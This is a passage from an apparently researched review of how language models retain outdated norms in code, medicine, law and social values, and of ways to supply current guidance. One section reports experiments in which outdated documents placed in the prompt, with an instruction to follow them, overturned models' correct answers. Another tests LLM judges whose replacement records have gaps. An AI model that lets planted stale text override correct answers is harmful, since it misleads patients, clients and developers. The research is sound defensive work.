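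Many of the vulnerable versions would not have run in the test environment either. The study used Python 3.12, which no longer includes a module that many older libraries need for installation. In inline mode, only 7.6% to 26.3% of tasks had a CVE and also passed a check that the libraries installed and matched the code. The models' choices worked much better with older Python versions. On a second set of tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2's programs passed this check 91% of the time with Python 3.10 and 34% with Python 3.12.

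Requiring a model to specify a version also affects the result. In everyday use, a model often writes `import requests` without specifying a version, and a new installation then normally gets the latest release. The inline figures therefore overstate the risk for someone who asks a chatbot for a short program and installs the libraries separately. They are more relevant to coding agents, which Twist and Zhang found usually specify a version when they add a dependency. But an agent can look up the latest release, and PinTrace did not test agents.

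Once an old version is in a project, agents tend to leave it there. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested agents on projects whose dependency files pinned one of ten popular packages to a version with a published CVE. Each of the nine combinations of model and agent program installed the vulnerable version in all 30 of its runs. Only Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the CVE, in 28 runs with one agent program and 15 with another, always after installing the package.

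### Safety instructions and supplied versions

PinTrace also tested two ways to reduce the number of vulnerable versions chosen in inline mode. The first added an instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs. The second supplied a suitable version of each library in the prompt, using the newest release without a CVE where there was one. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one CVE.

| Model | Original prompt | With safety instruction | With versions supplied |
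|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

The instruction made little difference, with effects ranging from a 2.2-point reduction to a 4.3-point increase. This suggests that the models could not reliably match a version number to its CVEs from memory. If they could, and had chosen vulnerable versions only out of habit, a reminder should have helped more.

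Supplying the versions worked much better, lowering the rate to between 10.9% and 27.6% across the ten models. Some tasks remained vulnerable because about 9% of the libraries had no release without a CVE. The models also added libraries that were not on the list and chose versions for those themselves. Adding descriptions of the libraries' functions to the prompt made little further difference to security.

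With the supplied versions, the models' programs worked about as often as before or more often. On the second set of tasks, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs that passed their tests rose from 7% to 46%, mainly because the libraries now installed successfully. GPT-5.4 had few installation problems to begin with, and its share fell from 49% to 47%.

This test shows that models will usually use a safe version when someone gives them one. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers chose the versions from the same database they used to score the answers. A list from February 2026 would miss any flaw that became public in March, so a developer using this method has to keep the list up to date or check the versions again before installing them.

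## Superseded standards in medicine, law and social values

Outdated standards are harder to detect in medicine and law than in code. A program that calls a removed function stops with an error, and package registries date every library release, but no error stops a doctor from following a superseded guideline or a lawyer from citing an overruled case. In medical tests, models have given outdated recommendations, though less consistently than in code. In the main legal test, models mostly erred by applying new law to cases that old law governs. With social values, people may disagree about which norm is current or whether the newer one is better.

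### Medical questions whose answers changed

A *systematic review* gathers all the studies on a medical question and judges what they show together. Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in these reviews, updates many of them as new evidence appears. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected the abstracts of Cochrane's reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and used a language model to turn each one into a question and a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the 512 whose verdict had changed form a test called MedChangeQA. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked every label in the test.

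The most common change was from "not enough information" to a firm conclusion. In 2011, for example, a review of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections called for larger studies. The 2019 version concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk of further infections, though the benefit may be small and bacteria may become resistant.

Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory. Vladika and colleagues scored the answers twice, once against the old verdicts and once against the new ones. They used *F1*, which combines how often a model is right when it gives a verdict with the share of that verdict's cases it finds, and averaged it over the three verdicts.

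| Model | F1 on old verdicts | F1 on new verdicts | Answers giving the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |

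Six of the eight models scored better on the old verdicts, and two on the new ones. These figures are too weak to support Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that all eight consistently rely on outdated knowledge. Random guessing among three verdicts would give the old one a third of the time, and the models gave it in 32% to 41% of answers. Scores this close to guessing suggest that the questions were hard for the models in general.

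The full set of 16,501 questions gives somewhat better evidence. The average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although the models' training data ran into 2023. The models sometimes cited the reviews they relied on, many of which were a decade old.

To look for a cause, Vladika and colleagues searched OLMo 2's published training text for the title of every review. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones, because older reviews have had longer to spread across the web. The same accumulation favours old function names in code. However, OLMo 2 was one of the two models that scored better on the new verdicts. The counts also include pages that mention a review only to say that a newer one has replaced it. They show how a model could learn outdated medicine, but not that this caused the wrong answers.

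### From an old review to a possible harm

Necrotising enterocolitis is a dangerous bowel disease of premature babies. A 2014 Cochrane review concluded that probiotics (live microorganisms given with feeds) prevent severe cases and deaths, and that the evidence "strongly supports a change in practice". The 2023 version rated the evidence as low to moderate in certainty. It concluded that further large trials were needed, particularly in extremely premature babies, before anyone used the results to set policy.

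When Vladika and colleagues asked Mistral 24B, a model released in January 2025, whether probiotics reduce the risk, it answered that they can and cited the 2014 Cochrane review. A doctor who trusted this answer might consider the question settled and routinely give probiotics to the smallest babies, for whom the evidence is weakest. The live organisms in probiotics can cause infections in such fragile patients. The doctor might also see no reason to tell the parents about the uncertainty or to enrol the baby in a trial.

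This harm is possible but has not been observed, since nobody followed any patients. The 2023 review did not find that probiotics fail, so a hospital that gives them is not necessarily making a mistake. The model was wrong to present the 2014 level of confidence in probiotics as current.

In another example, a 2006 review found little evidence for or against routine malaria prevention drugs for people with sickle cell disease in regions with malaria, and the 2019 version concluded that the drugs are beneficial. Llama 3.3 answered that doctors do not recommend them, and a patient who followed this advice could go without useful protection. Vladika and colleagues describe the answer as outdated, but it matches neither review. A tester has to compare a wrong answer with the actual old recommendation before calling it outdated.

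### Testing models on successive guidelines

Professional societies use evidence to write *clinical guidelines*, which are recommendations to doctors on how to care for a given kind of patient. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) linked successive versions of guidelines from the same society and extracted 721 differences between an old version and the current one. They turned each difference into a multiple-choice question that describes a case and names the guideline and its year. The options are the current recommendation, the older one, two plausible but wrong alternatives, and "I do not know".

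When the stronger models answered wrongly, they chose outdated recommendations much more often than invented ones. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the older one 15% of the time, and either of the two invented alternatives 3% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 55%, 25% and 14%. This is the best evidence in medicine that models retain superseded standards, although a recommendation experts once made is bound to be more plausible than one written to be wrong.

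Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at a model's knowledge cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text because other authors have had less time to cite them.

The researchers then changed the year in each question so that the older recommendation became the correct answer. One case concerns a 45-year-old Korean woman with diabetes, a large waist and a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2. Under the 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, she isn't obese, because the threshold is a BMI of 25. Under the 2024 guideline, her waist measurement can confirm excess fat, and her diabetes then makes it clinical obesity. A doctor reading her 2022 records would need the older rule to understand why nobody diagnosed her with obesity.

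Models did far worse on the historical questions than on the current ones. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 79.7% on current questions and 37.7% on historical ones. Across the models, the historical score was between 25% and 54% of the current score. If models simply gave the answer that appeared most often in their training data, the older guidelines should have been easier to recall. Later training may have taught the models to prefer current medical advice, but nobody has tested this explanation.

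The questions may also explain part of the gap. Each scenario was based on a change in the guidelines and stayed the same for both years. In one published example, a hospital plans a checklist with automatically filled fields and warnings for abnormal values, and the current recommendation is the option that best fits those plans. Such a hint would raise the score on the current question and lower it on the historical one.

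Guan and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with an old and a new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Ideally, a model would switch from one to the other in the year of the update. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no recognisable pattern. The standard was strict, since each pattern consisted of dozens of separate answers. It also required models to agree with the old recommendation in years before the old guideline existed, so a careful model could fail. Even so, GPT-5's answers were evidently not based on a reliable timeline of the guidelines.

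### Failures with the new guideline in the prompt

Models make mistakes even when they don't have to remember the new rule. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, extracted 1,709 changed recommendations from successive guidelines and set up three conditions:

- With *full evidence*, the model received the old recommendation, its year, and the relevant passage of the new guideline.
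- In the *prior-only* condition, it received the old recommendation and its year, and had to give current guidance.
- In the *closed-book* condition, it received only the clinical topic.

The published success rates cover the full-evidence answers, so they measure how well models use a new guideline, not how often they rely on an old one from memory. GPT-5 judged whether each answer reflected the change at all, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every important part of the change.

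| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included all of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models in the study, left out or distorted part of the change in 22% of its answers. Larger models did better overall, but within a model family, the gap between reflecting a change and including all of it did not shrink by a statistically significant amount as models got larger.

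Qwen3-4B missed part of the change in 41.5% of its answers but kept superseded guidance in only 5.9%. More often it dropped a condition, such as which patients the new rule covers, or misstated how strongly the guideline recommends something. It kept old content most often when a revision changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) and least often when a revision added something new (3.0%). This makes sense, since a weakened recommendation still looks much like the original, while an addition has no earlier version to keep.

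An instruction to put the new evidence first lowered the share of answers containing superseded guidance from 5.9% to 4.3%. It had no measurable effect on how often Qwen3-4B included the whole change.

Two surgeons checked 300 of the answers, a sample chosen to include extra cases of the harder kinds. They judged 144 answers incomplete and 61 of those clinically wrong as well. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5 both to extract the changes and to judge the answers, which could introduce a shared bias. The surgeons' ratings reduce that worry, because the surgeons found an even larger gap in the sample than GPT-5 did.

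### Why the newest law may not apply

Under the principle of *non-retroactivity*, a new statute normally governs only what happens after it takes effect, and earlier events remain under the law in force at the time. Suppose someone guaranteed another person's debt in 2016, a new law on guarantees took effect in 2021, and a dispute over the guarantee reached a court in 2023. The judge will generally apply the law in force in 2016.

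There are exceptions, such as when a court applies a newer provision to earlier events to fill a gap in the old law or to better protect the parties' rights. A lawyer therefore has to work out which event decides the case, when it happened, and whether an exception applies. Restricting a search to the statutes in force on a given date helps only after someone has determined which date matters.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested this with China's Civil Code, which in 2021 combined and revised several older statutes. They collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of them decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. The models saw the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the provisions that apply. The answer key was the list of provisions that the court had cited. The score for each case is

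provisions cited in the right version / provisions cited by the court, the model or both

Suppose the court applied the old versions of two provisions. A model that names one of them correctly and gives the Code's version of the other scores 1/2. If it also names an irrelevant provision, it scores 1/3.

On samples of these cases, all nine models scored above 0.70 where the Civil Code applied and below 0.25 where the older law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the Code to a case under the older law. The reverse mistake accounted for at most 14%.

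This is the opposite of the habit that Wang and colleagues found in old-style code, but the cause may be similar. The case descriptions came from judgments written in 2022 or later, and most recent writing about Chinese civil disputes presumably cites the Civil Code. A model that continues recent-looking legal text the way such text usually continues would cite the Code too. Huang and colleagues did not examine training data, so this explanation is a guess.

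Lack of knowledge explains little of the failure. Huang and colleagues showed the models 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Civil Code or an older statute. In one pair, the Code lets children of a dead brother or sister inherit in that person's place, while the earlier Succession Law gave this right only to the descendants of a dead child. The models identified the right statute 88% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about when old or new law applies.

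A reminder helped many models use this knowledge. The weaker of two hints only drew attention to the timing of events and retroactivity, while the stronger one briefly explained non-retroactivity and its exceptions. With the stronger hint, the reasoning version of Qwen3-80B rose from 0.028 to 0.512 on the old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 gained much less, and stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 with the weaker hint. A reminder can only help a model use knowledge it already has, which may be why the reminder about vulnerable library versions helped so little.

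The even split of cases also affects how much the bias matters in practice. Over time, fewer disputes will concern events from before the Code took effect in 2021, so a model that always cites it will be right more often. It will still cite the wrong law for people whose contracts or inheritances are governed by the earlier rules.

### Precedents that a later court overruled

In the United States and other common-law countries, courts also follow earlier decisions, called *precedents*. A later court can *overrule* a precedent by declaring that courts should no longer follow it. The old opinion and the many documents that cited it with approval remain unchanged.

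Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority had explicitly overruled an earlier decision. They gave each model the full text of the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named every overruled case for 73% of the opinions, and GPT-5 did so for 71%. A smaller Gemini model scored 33%, and the other two models scored 2% or less.

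Some answers could mislead a lawyer because they were incomplete. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled both *Booth v. Maryland* (1987) and *South Carolina v. Gathers* (1989), but one answer named only *Gathers* as overruled. A reader would not learn from it that *Booth* was no longer good law.

The errors were different when the question named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. GPT-5 wrongly said no for 55 of the 236 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131. Both models always rejected the impossible claim that the earlier case had overruled the later one, but they could do that by comparing the dates alone.

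GPT-5 named the overruled cases correctly for 82% of opinions from 1954 onwards, 54% from 1882 to 1953, and 35% from before 1882, though the oldest group has only 17 pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to older legal language and mostly modern training data.

The models were given the overruling opinion, so the test measured reading rather than how often a model cites an overruled case from memory. Citing from memory would be the closer parallel to deprecated code. The task was also easier than much legal research because Zhang and colleagues left out cases in which a court narrowed a precedent or declined to extend it without overruling it. Such cases are common, and lawyers can disagree about how much of the precedent remains.

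### The value lock-in argument

No official body issues social values. A parliament can change the law on a given date, but people change their minds about right and wrong over years or generations, and rarely all at the same time.

Some researchers worry that AI could slow or stop such changes, a risk they call *value lock-in*. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that a model learns the values of its time from its training text and from the people who rate its answers. Those values include moral mistakes that people of the time do not recognise. Millions of users then take advice from the model and may adopt its views. If their writing and ratings train the next model, they reinforce the same values. In the past, moral progress such as the abolition of slavery countered this kind of entrenchment, and Qiu and colleagues fear that AI could make such progress less able to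 do so.

Some evidence supports parts of the argument. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20% for at least two months. The second result shows AI changing firmly held beliefs, so its influence could speed up moral change as well as slow it down. Nobody has yet observed the full loop, in which a model influences society and society then influences the next model.

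### Learning from nine centuries of text

Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym to let researchers study the problem with historical data. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, legal documents and speeches. For each of the nine centuries from the 13th to the 21st, they trained two Llama 3 models further on that century's text, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. Each of the 18 models stands in for the people of its century.

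To compare values, they put 5,104 questions to a model and summarised its answers as 19 numbers, covering matters such as which moral rule it favours in a dilemma. Two models have similar values if their lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. ProgressGym uses this measure in three tasks:

- In *PG-Follow*, an AI receives the preferences of one century after another and has to stay close to each in turn.
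- In *PG-Predict*, it receives the same preferences but earns more credit for matching the values of later centuries.
- In *PG-Coevolve*, the AI's output also trains the stand-in for the public. The score depends on how close that simulated public comes to the values of later centuries.

The simplest method retrained the AI on each century's preferences as they arrived. Two others forecast preferences by extending recent trends, then trained the AI on the forecasts. The best results came sometimes from the first method and sometimes from the more elaborate forecasting method, while the simpler forecasting method consistently did worse than the best method. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

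The stand-ins are also imperfect. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, so a version trained further on 13th-century documents has still been exposed to later ideas. The surviving documents are overwhelmingly in English and come disproportionately from people who could write. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of cultural diversity and report that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

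### A mathematical model of lock-in

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied lock-in with equations and simulations instead of language models. Each simulated person has a set of values and a personal AI assistant that keeps an estimate of those values. The values that suit society best change with circumstances. At each step, the person learns from circumstances and the assistant updates its estimate. Because that estimate is always slightly out of date, the assistant's influence pulls the person back towards earlier values.

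In the simplest case, with one person and circumstances that change at a constant speed, the person's values settle at a fixed distance behind. Measured in time steps, the lag is

lag = (1 + *α* / *λ*) / *w*

Here *w* is how quickly the person learns from circumstances, *α* is how strongly the assistant influences the person, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. With the study's standard settings (*w* = 0.05, *α* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.1), the person is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's influence, the lag would be 20 steps. If *α* rises to 0.5, the lag grows to 120 steps. If only *λ* rises to 0.5, the lag shrinks to 24 steps.

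The people in the model decide how much to use the assistant by how well it matches their own values, so a person whose values are as outdated as the assistant's does not notice the problem and keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. In an extended version of the model, institutions respond to what people think, so the lag slows down the institutions too.

The proposed remedy is *adaptive alignment*, in which the assistant's influence weakens when a person's values fall far behind circumstances and returns once they catch up. A simulated population recovered from a sudden change much better with this kind of assistant. To build one, a developer would need to measure how far a person's values are from those their circumstances call for. The researchers defined the right values in their simulation, but a real developer has no such reference.

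### Newer does not mean better

Societies can also lose values worth keeping. A country may weaken its protections for minorities or come to accept cruelty it once rejected, and an AI that adopted every such change would help entrench it. Tomašev and colleagues assume in their equations that whatever direction society takes is the right one, but they acknowledge that holding on to older preferences could protect people if human rights were eroding.

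Qiu and colleagues reply that their approach is value-neutral because it makes no assumption about where moral progress leads. They don't list good values, but PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve still give higher scores to the values of later centuries. Suppose there are only three centuries, and the first century's values have a similarity of 0.5 to those of each later one. Under the PG-Predict rule, an AI that matches the third century exactly earns 3 points, and one that matches the first earns 2. Only PG-Follow, which rewards keeping pace with each century, avoids this preference.

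The historical texts become much less religious after the 17th century. Readers will disagree about whether that was progress, a loss, or neither, and the dates of the texts can't settle the question.

A stronger reply is that an assistant can avoid holding people back without pushing them towards whatever is new. Tomašev and colleagues argue that people should keep the freedom to develop their own views. They also draw on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice weighs the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. His view gives no automatic priority to the newest or oldest values.

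Two communities can also hold different values without either being outdated. In one example, two groups live in different conditions, and the best values for them are +1 and −1 on a scale. If social pressure to agree is very strong, both groups end up at 0, which suits neither. An AI developer can have a similar effect by giving every user an assistant with the same fixed values. One suggested remedy is to use principles that vary with context, though someone still has to decide which differences between communities an assistant should respect.

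### What a tester has to record

The dated list of changes that works for code needs different entries in each field.

| Field | Who declares the change | How sharply it is dated | Can old and new both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code library | Its maintainers | By release | Yes, for different installed versions |
| Medicine | Review groups and professional societies, often several at once | By publication, though practice changes gradually | Yes, where societies differ or someone is judging past care |
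| Statute | A legislature | By effective date, with exceptions | Yes, for events on either side of that date |
| Precedent | A later court | By decision, if the court overrules it outright | Sometimes, if the court only narrowed the old rule |
| Social values | Nobody with general authority | Over years or generations | People often disagree |

For a medical question, a tester should name the medical society, the year and the patient group, because "current guidance" can mean several documents. For a legal question, the tester needs the place and date of the event that determines which law applies, because using today's date can lead to the wrong statute.

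Most questions about values have no agreed correct answer. A tester can check whether a model accurately describes what a given group believed at a given time, and whether it presents a disputed view as settled. Marking the newest view as correct would bias the test toward one side of the dispute.

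## Supplying current guidance when the model is used

The quickest way to correct an outdated norm is to put the current rule in the prompt. This requires no change to the model's weights and works even if the rule changed after the knowledge cutoff. A user can paste in a page of documentation, a program can retrieve one automatically, or a project can keep a file of standing instructions that the model reads before each task.

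Supplying current guidance works only if five steps succeed in turn. Someone, or the model itself, has to notice that the task needs current guidance. The search has to find the right document, and that document has to be current. The model then has to follow it rather than what it learned in training, and the result has to work. If each step independently succeeded 90% of the time, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

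The last step, the model's use of the guidance, is the easiest to study because a researcher can give the model the right page and observe its response.

### With the right page already in the prompt

Ashik and colleagues supplied current guidance for their 270 API changes, which comprised 45 deprecations or removals, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. They asked eleven models to write a short program using the new form of each function. Every prompt described the change, for instance that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and that programmers should call `numpy.histogram` directly. A fuller prompt added the official documentation, and the fullest also asked the model to reason about the change first and check its own code afterwards.

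Another model judged whether each program had adopted the change at least in part.

| Prompt | Adopted the change | Ran, among those that adopted it | Adopted it and ran, among all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning and a self-check | 95% | 74% | 67% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the most useful because a program that ignores the change is no help even if it runs. Ashik and colleagues report an 11.33% benefit from the reasoning prompts, but that is a relative gain. The share of programs that ran rose by about 7.5 percentage points, mostly because of the self-check.

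A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Modified functions produced the hardest conflicts. Their names usually stay the same while their parameters change, so the old call still looks right. Even with the documentation in the prompt, of the programs that adopted such a change, only 58% ran.

With the fullest prompt, 195 of the 2,970 outputs did not adopt the change at all. Of these, 42.1% left it out completely, 16.4% used only the old API, and 12.3% mixed old and new. GPT-4o mini, for example, had the documentation for `numpy.unique_values` but called the older `numpy.unique` and used the new name for a variable. Only about 1% of all outputs therefore used the old API alone, though some of the omissions also reflected older practice. In 43.4% of the failures on modified functions, the model named the right function but did not apply the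 change to its parameters.

Another 781 programs adopted the change but did not run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and false assumptions about the function's behaviour caused 16%. Nearly half (47.9%) were unrelated to the change and were mostly syntax errors and similar mistakes.

That 66% is a poor estimate of how often documentation works today, because a current model would presumably make fewer elementary mistakes than the eleven in the study. Ten of those were open models with 1.3 to 34 billion weights, the other was GPT-4o mini, and all were trained on data that ended in 2023 or earlier. The trouble with changed parameters is more likely to persist in current models, since GPT-5.5 also confused parameters between versions when it wrote them from memory.

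### Which parts of the documentation help

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a model one kind of information from the documentation at a time. Their main test covers 856 Python functions that were new or had changed since December 2023. They kept only tasks that the model, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion weights, had failed three times without help. To pass, a program had to run and use the intended function correctly.

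| Information in the prompt | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how the function behaves | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| The function's source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

Usage examples helped most by a wide margin, and they were also the most helpful for five other models. An explanation alone barely helped, probably because it doesn't show the model what to write.

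Adding the name and parameters to the examples raised the pass rate from 61.2% to 71.4% on existing functions that had changed, which is the case that matters for outdated practice, but made almost no difference on entirely new functions. An example shows one working call, which may not reveal that a parameter the model learned in training has been removed or moved. The parameter list does show this, but the documentation in *LibEvoBench* left it out.

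### When the model has to find the page

In practice nobody knows in advance which page a task needs. A typical retrieval system cuts its documents into passages and converts each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the request in the same way and adds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the request's to the prompt.

Liu and colleagues replaced the hand-picked information with the top five results of such a search. With every kind of information available, the pass rate fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Searches that missed the right function caused only some of this loss. On 960 tasks where the search did find the right function, the rate was still 6.4 points lower than with the hand-picked page. The experiment can't show whether this was because the search returned only part of the information or because the other results distracted the model.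 Pasting in the right page can therefore work better than using a retrieval system, even one that finds that page.

Embeddings also capture topic much better than time. The 2014 and 2023 versions of a medical review use nearly the same vocabulary, so a search about the treatment may rank either one first. *TEMPS* (Hassani, Romero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who led the World Health Organization between 2006 and 2017, where a passage about a different director's term matches the topic just as well as the right one.

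The proposed remedy adds a second score for how well the dates in a passage fit the dates in the question. On a benchmark of passages with similar content and different dates, it ranked the right passage first 25.4% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the best earlier method that took time into account. It still ranked a wrong passage first in about three cases out of four. The score is also based on when the events in a text took place, but a user asking about a rule needs to know whether the rule still applies.

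### Retrieving the law in force on the day

Researchers can test a stricter approach on German federal statutes, because every version of a provision has an effective date. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote questions whose answers depend on which version was in force. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January of that year. In another, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, the limit at the time, although the current limit would cover the whole loss.

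A language model drafted 697 questions, and two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312 of them. In 115 of those, the law had changed after the models' cutoffs. In the other 197, an older version of at least one provision governed the case.

Prior and colleagues compared models answering from memory, with web search, and with each of two retrieval systems. Both retrieval systems extracted the date of the facts from the question and discarded every version of a provision that was not in force on that date. After the model had identified the relevant statute, one system searched the remaining text by embedding, while the other let the model choose from the statute's table of contents. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct legal outcome, for questions that depend on a single provision.

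| Model | Law that applies | Memory | Web search | Dated retrieval, embedding | Dated retrieval, contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than cutoff | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-5.1 | Newer than cutoff | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Older version | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older version | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |

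Dated retrieval did best for every model. The choice between embeddings and a table of contents mattered little, which suggests most of the benefit came from having the right versions to choose from. Prior and colleagues also report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the date filter, but they give no figure.

Web search was much less dependable. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it than from memory. Scores with web search were also 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for cases set before late October 2014 than for later ones. The web mostly has the current text of a statute, which is the wrong text for an old case.

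The memory figures are probably too low. The models had instructions to answer only from the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient, but in this setting they received no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of 113 questions as a result. Correct outcomes, however, overstate how well the models understood the law, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer. GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome from memory in 40% of cases, but its reasoning was never fully correct. With dated retrieval, its reasoning was fully correct about half the time.

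The method also depends on the question stating the relevant date. A real client may mention several dates, and in the Chinese cases, models without a reminder often picked the wrong law.

### Outdated documents in the search results

Retrieval can itself introduce outdated guidance, because the web pages and forum answers that taught a model old practices are still online. For instance, IdenTrust's page on the withdrawn password standard would closely match a question about password rules.

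In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how much harm an outdated document in the prompt does. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies, all from dated official sources. For example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even when the heart still pumped normally. For each reversal, the researchers asked a model a question about it without any document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a short statement of the old recommendation and its year in the prompt. They counted a case as *poisoned* if the answer then became wrong.

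Models that answered correctly by themselves had little protection against outdated documents. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly by itself, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Among four open models with 7 to 72 billion weights, poisoning rates ranged from 17% to 91% across models and fields. The rates were lowest in software, at 17% to 35%. When the document was current, these models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials.

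The highest rates come from a rather unfair test, because the prompt introduced the old recommendation as the "most current" documentation and added, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". Ahmed and colleagues also tried a neutral heading with no such instruction, and poisoning fell from 75% to 37% for a Qwen model and from 66% to 30% for a Llama model. The neutral figures are the better guide to an ordinary search, and they still mean that an outdated document overturned about a third of the correct answers. The higher figures are also relevant, since many retrieval systems do instruct the model to rely on the documents.

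A date on the document is not enough to prevent this. A further test with 50 of the reversals kept the old evidence the same and changed only the date of the question, from a time when the recommendation applied to a time when it no longer did. The models barely adjusted. When the prompt also gave the date the recommendation stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 cases when that date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

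The result makes sense because a publication date doesn't show whether a rule is still in force. A rule may apply for decades or be withdrawn within a year. If the text is marked "withdrawn in 2023", the model only has to compare dates instead of guessing from a publication date such as "2014".

Ranking newer documents higher is a cruder safeguard. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on sets of one current and two outdated documents, and it reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate. It had little effect when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top. It would also be the wrong policy for the German auditor, who needs the older text.

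### Can a second model spot a replaced document?

Some developers have a second model, called a *judge*, check each answer before the user sees it. The judge may receive a record of which documents have replaced which. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what happens when that record has gaps.

They used 48 cases in which one RFC had replaced another. RFCs are internet-protocol documents, and their official index records every replacement. For each case, they wrote an answer that the judge should reject because it cited the old document after it had been replaced. They also wrote three correct answers to catch judges that object too readily. One cited the new document, one cited the old document as of a date when it was still current, and one cited an older document that a newer one had amended but not replaced.

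The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence revealing that one had replaced the other. When they also had a complete record of replacements, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 bad citations. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force.

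| Judge | No record | Record with gaps | Same record, labelled unverified | Same record, with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
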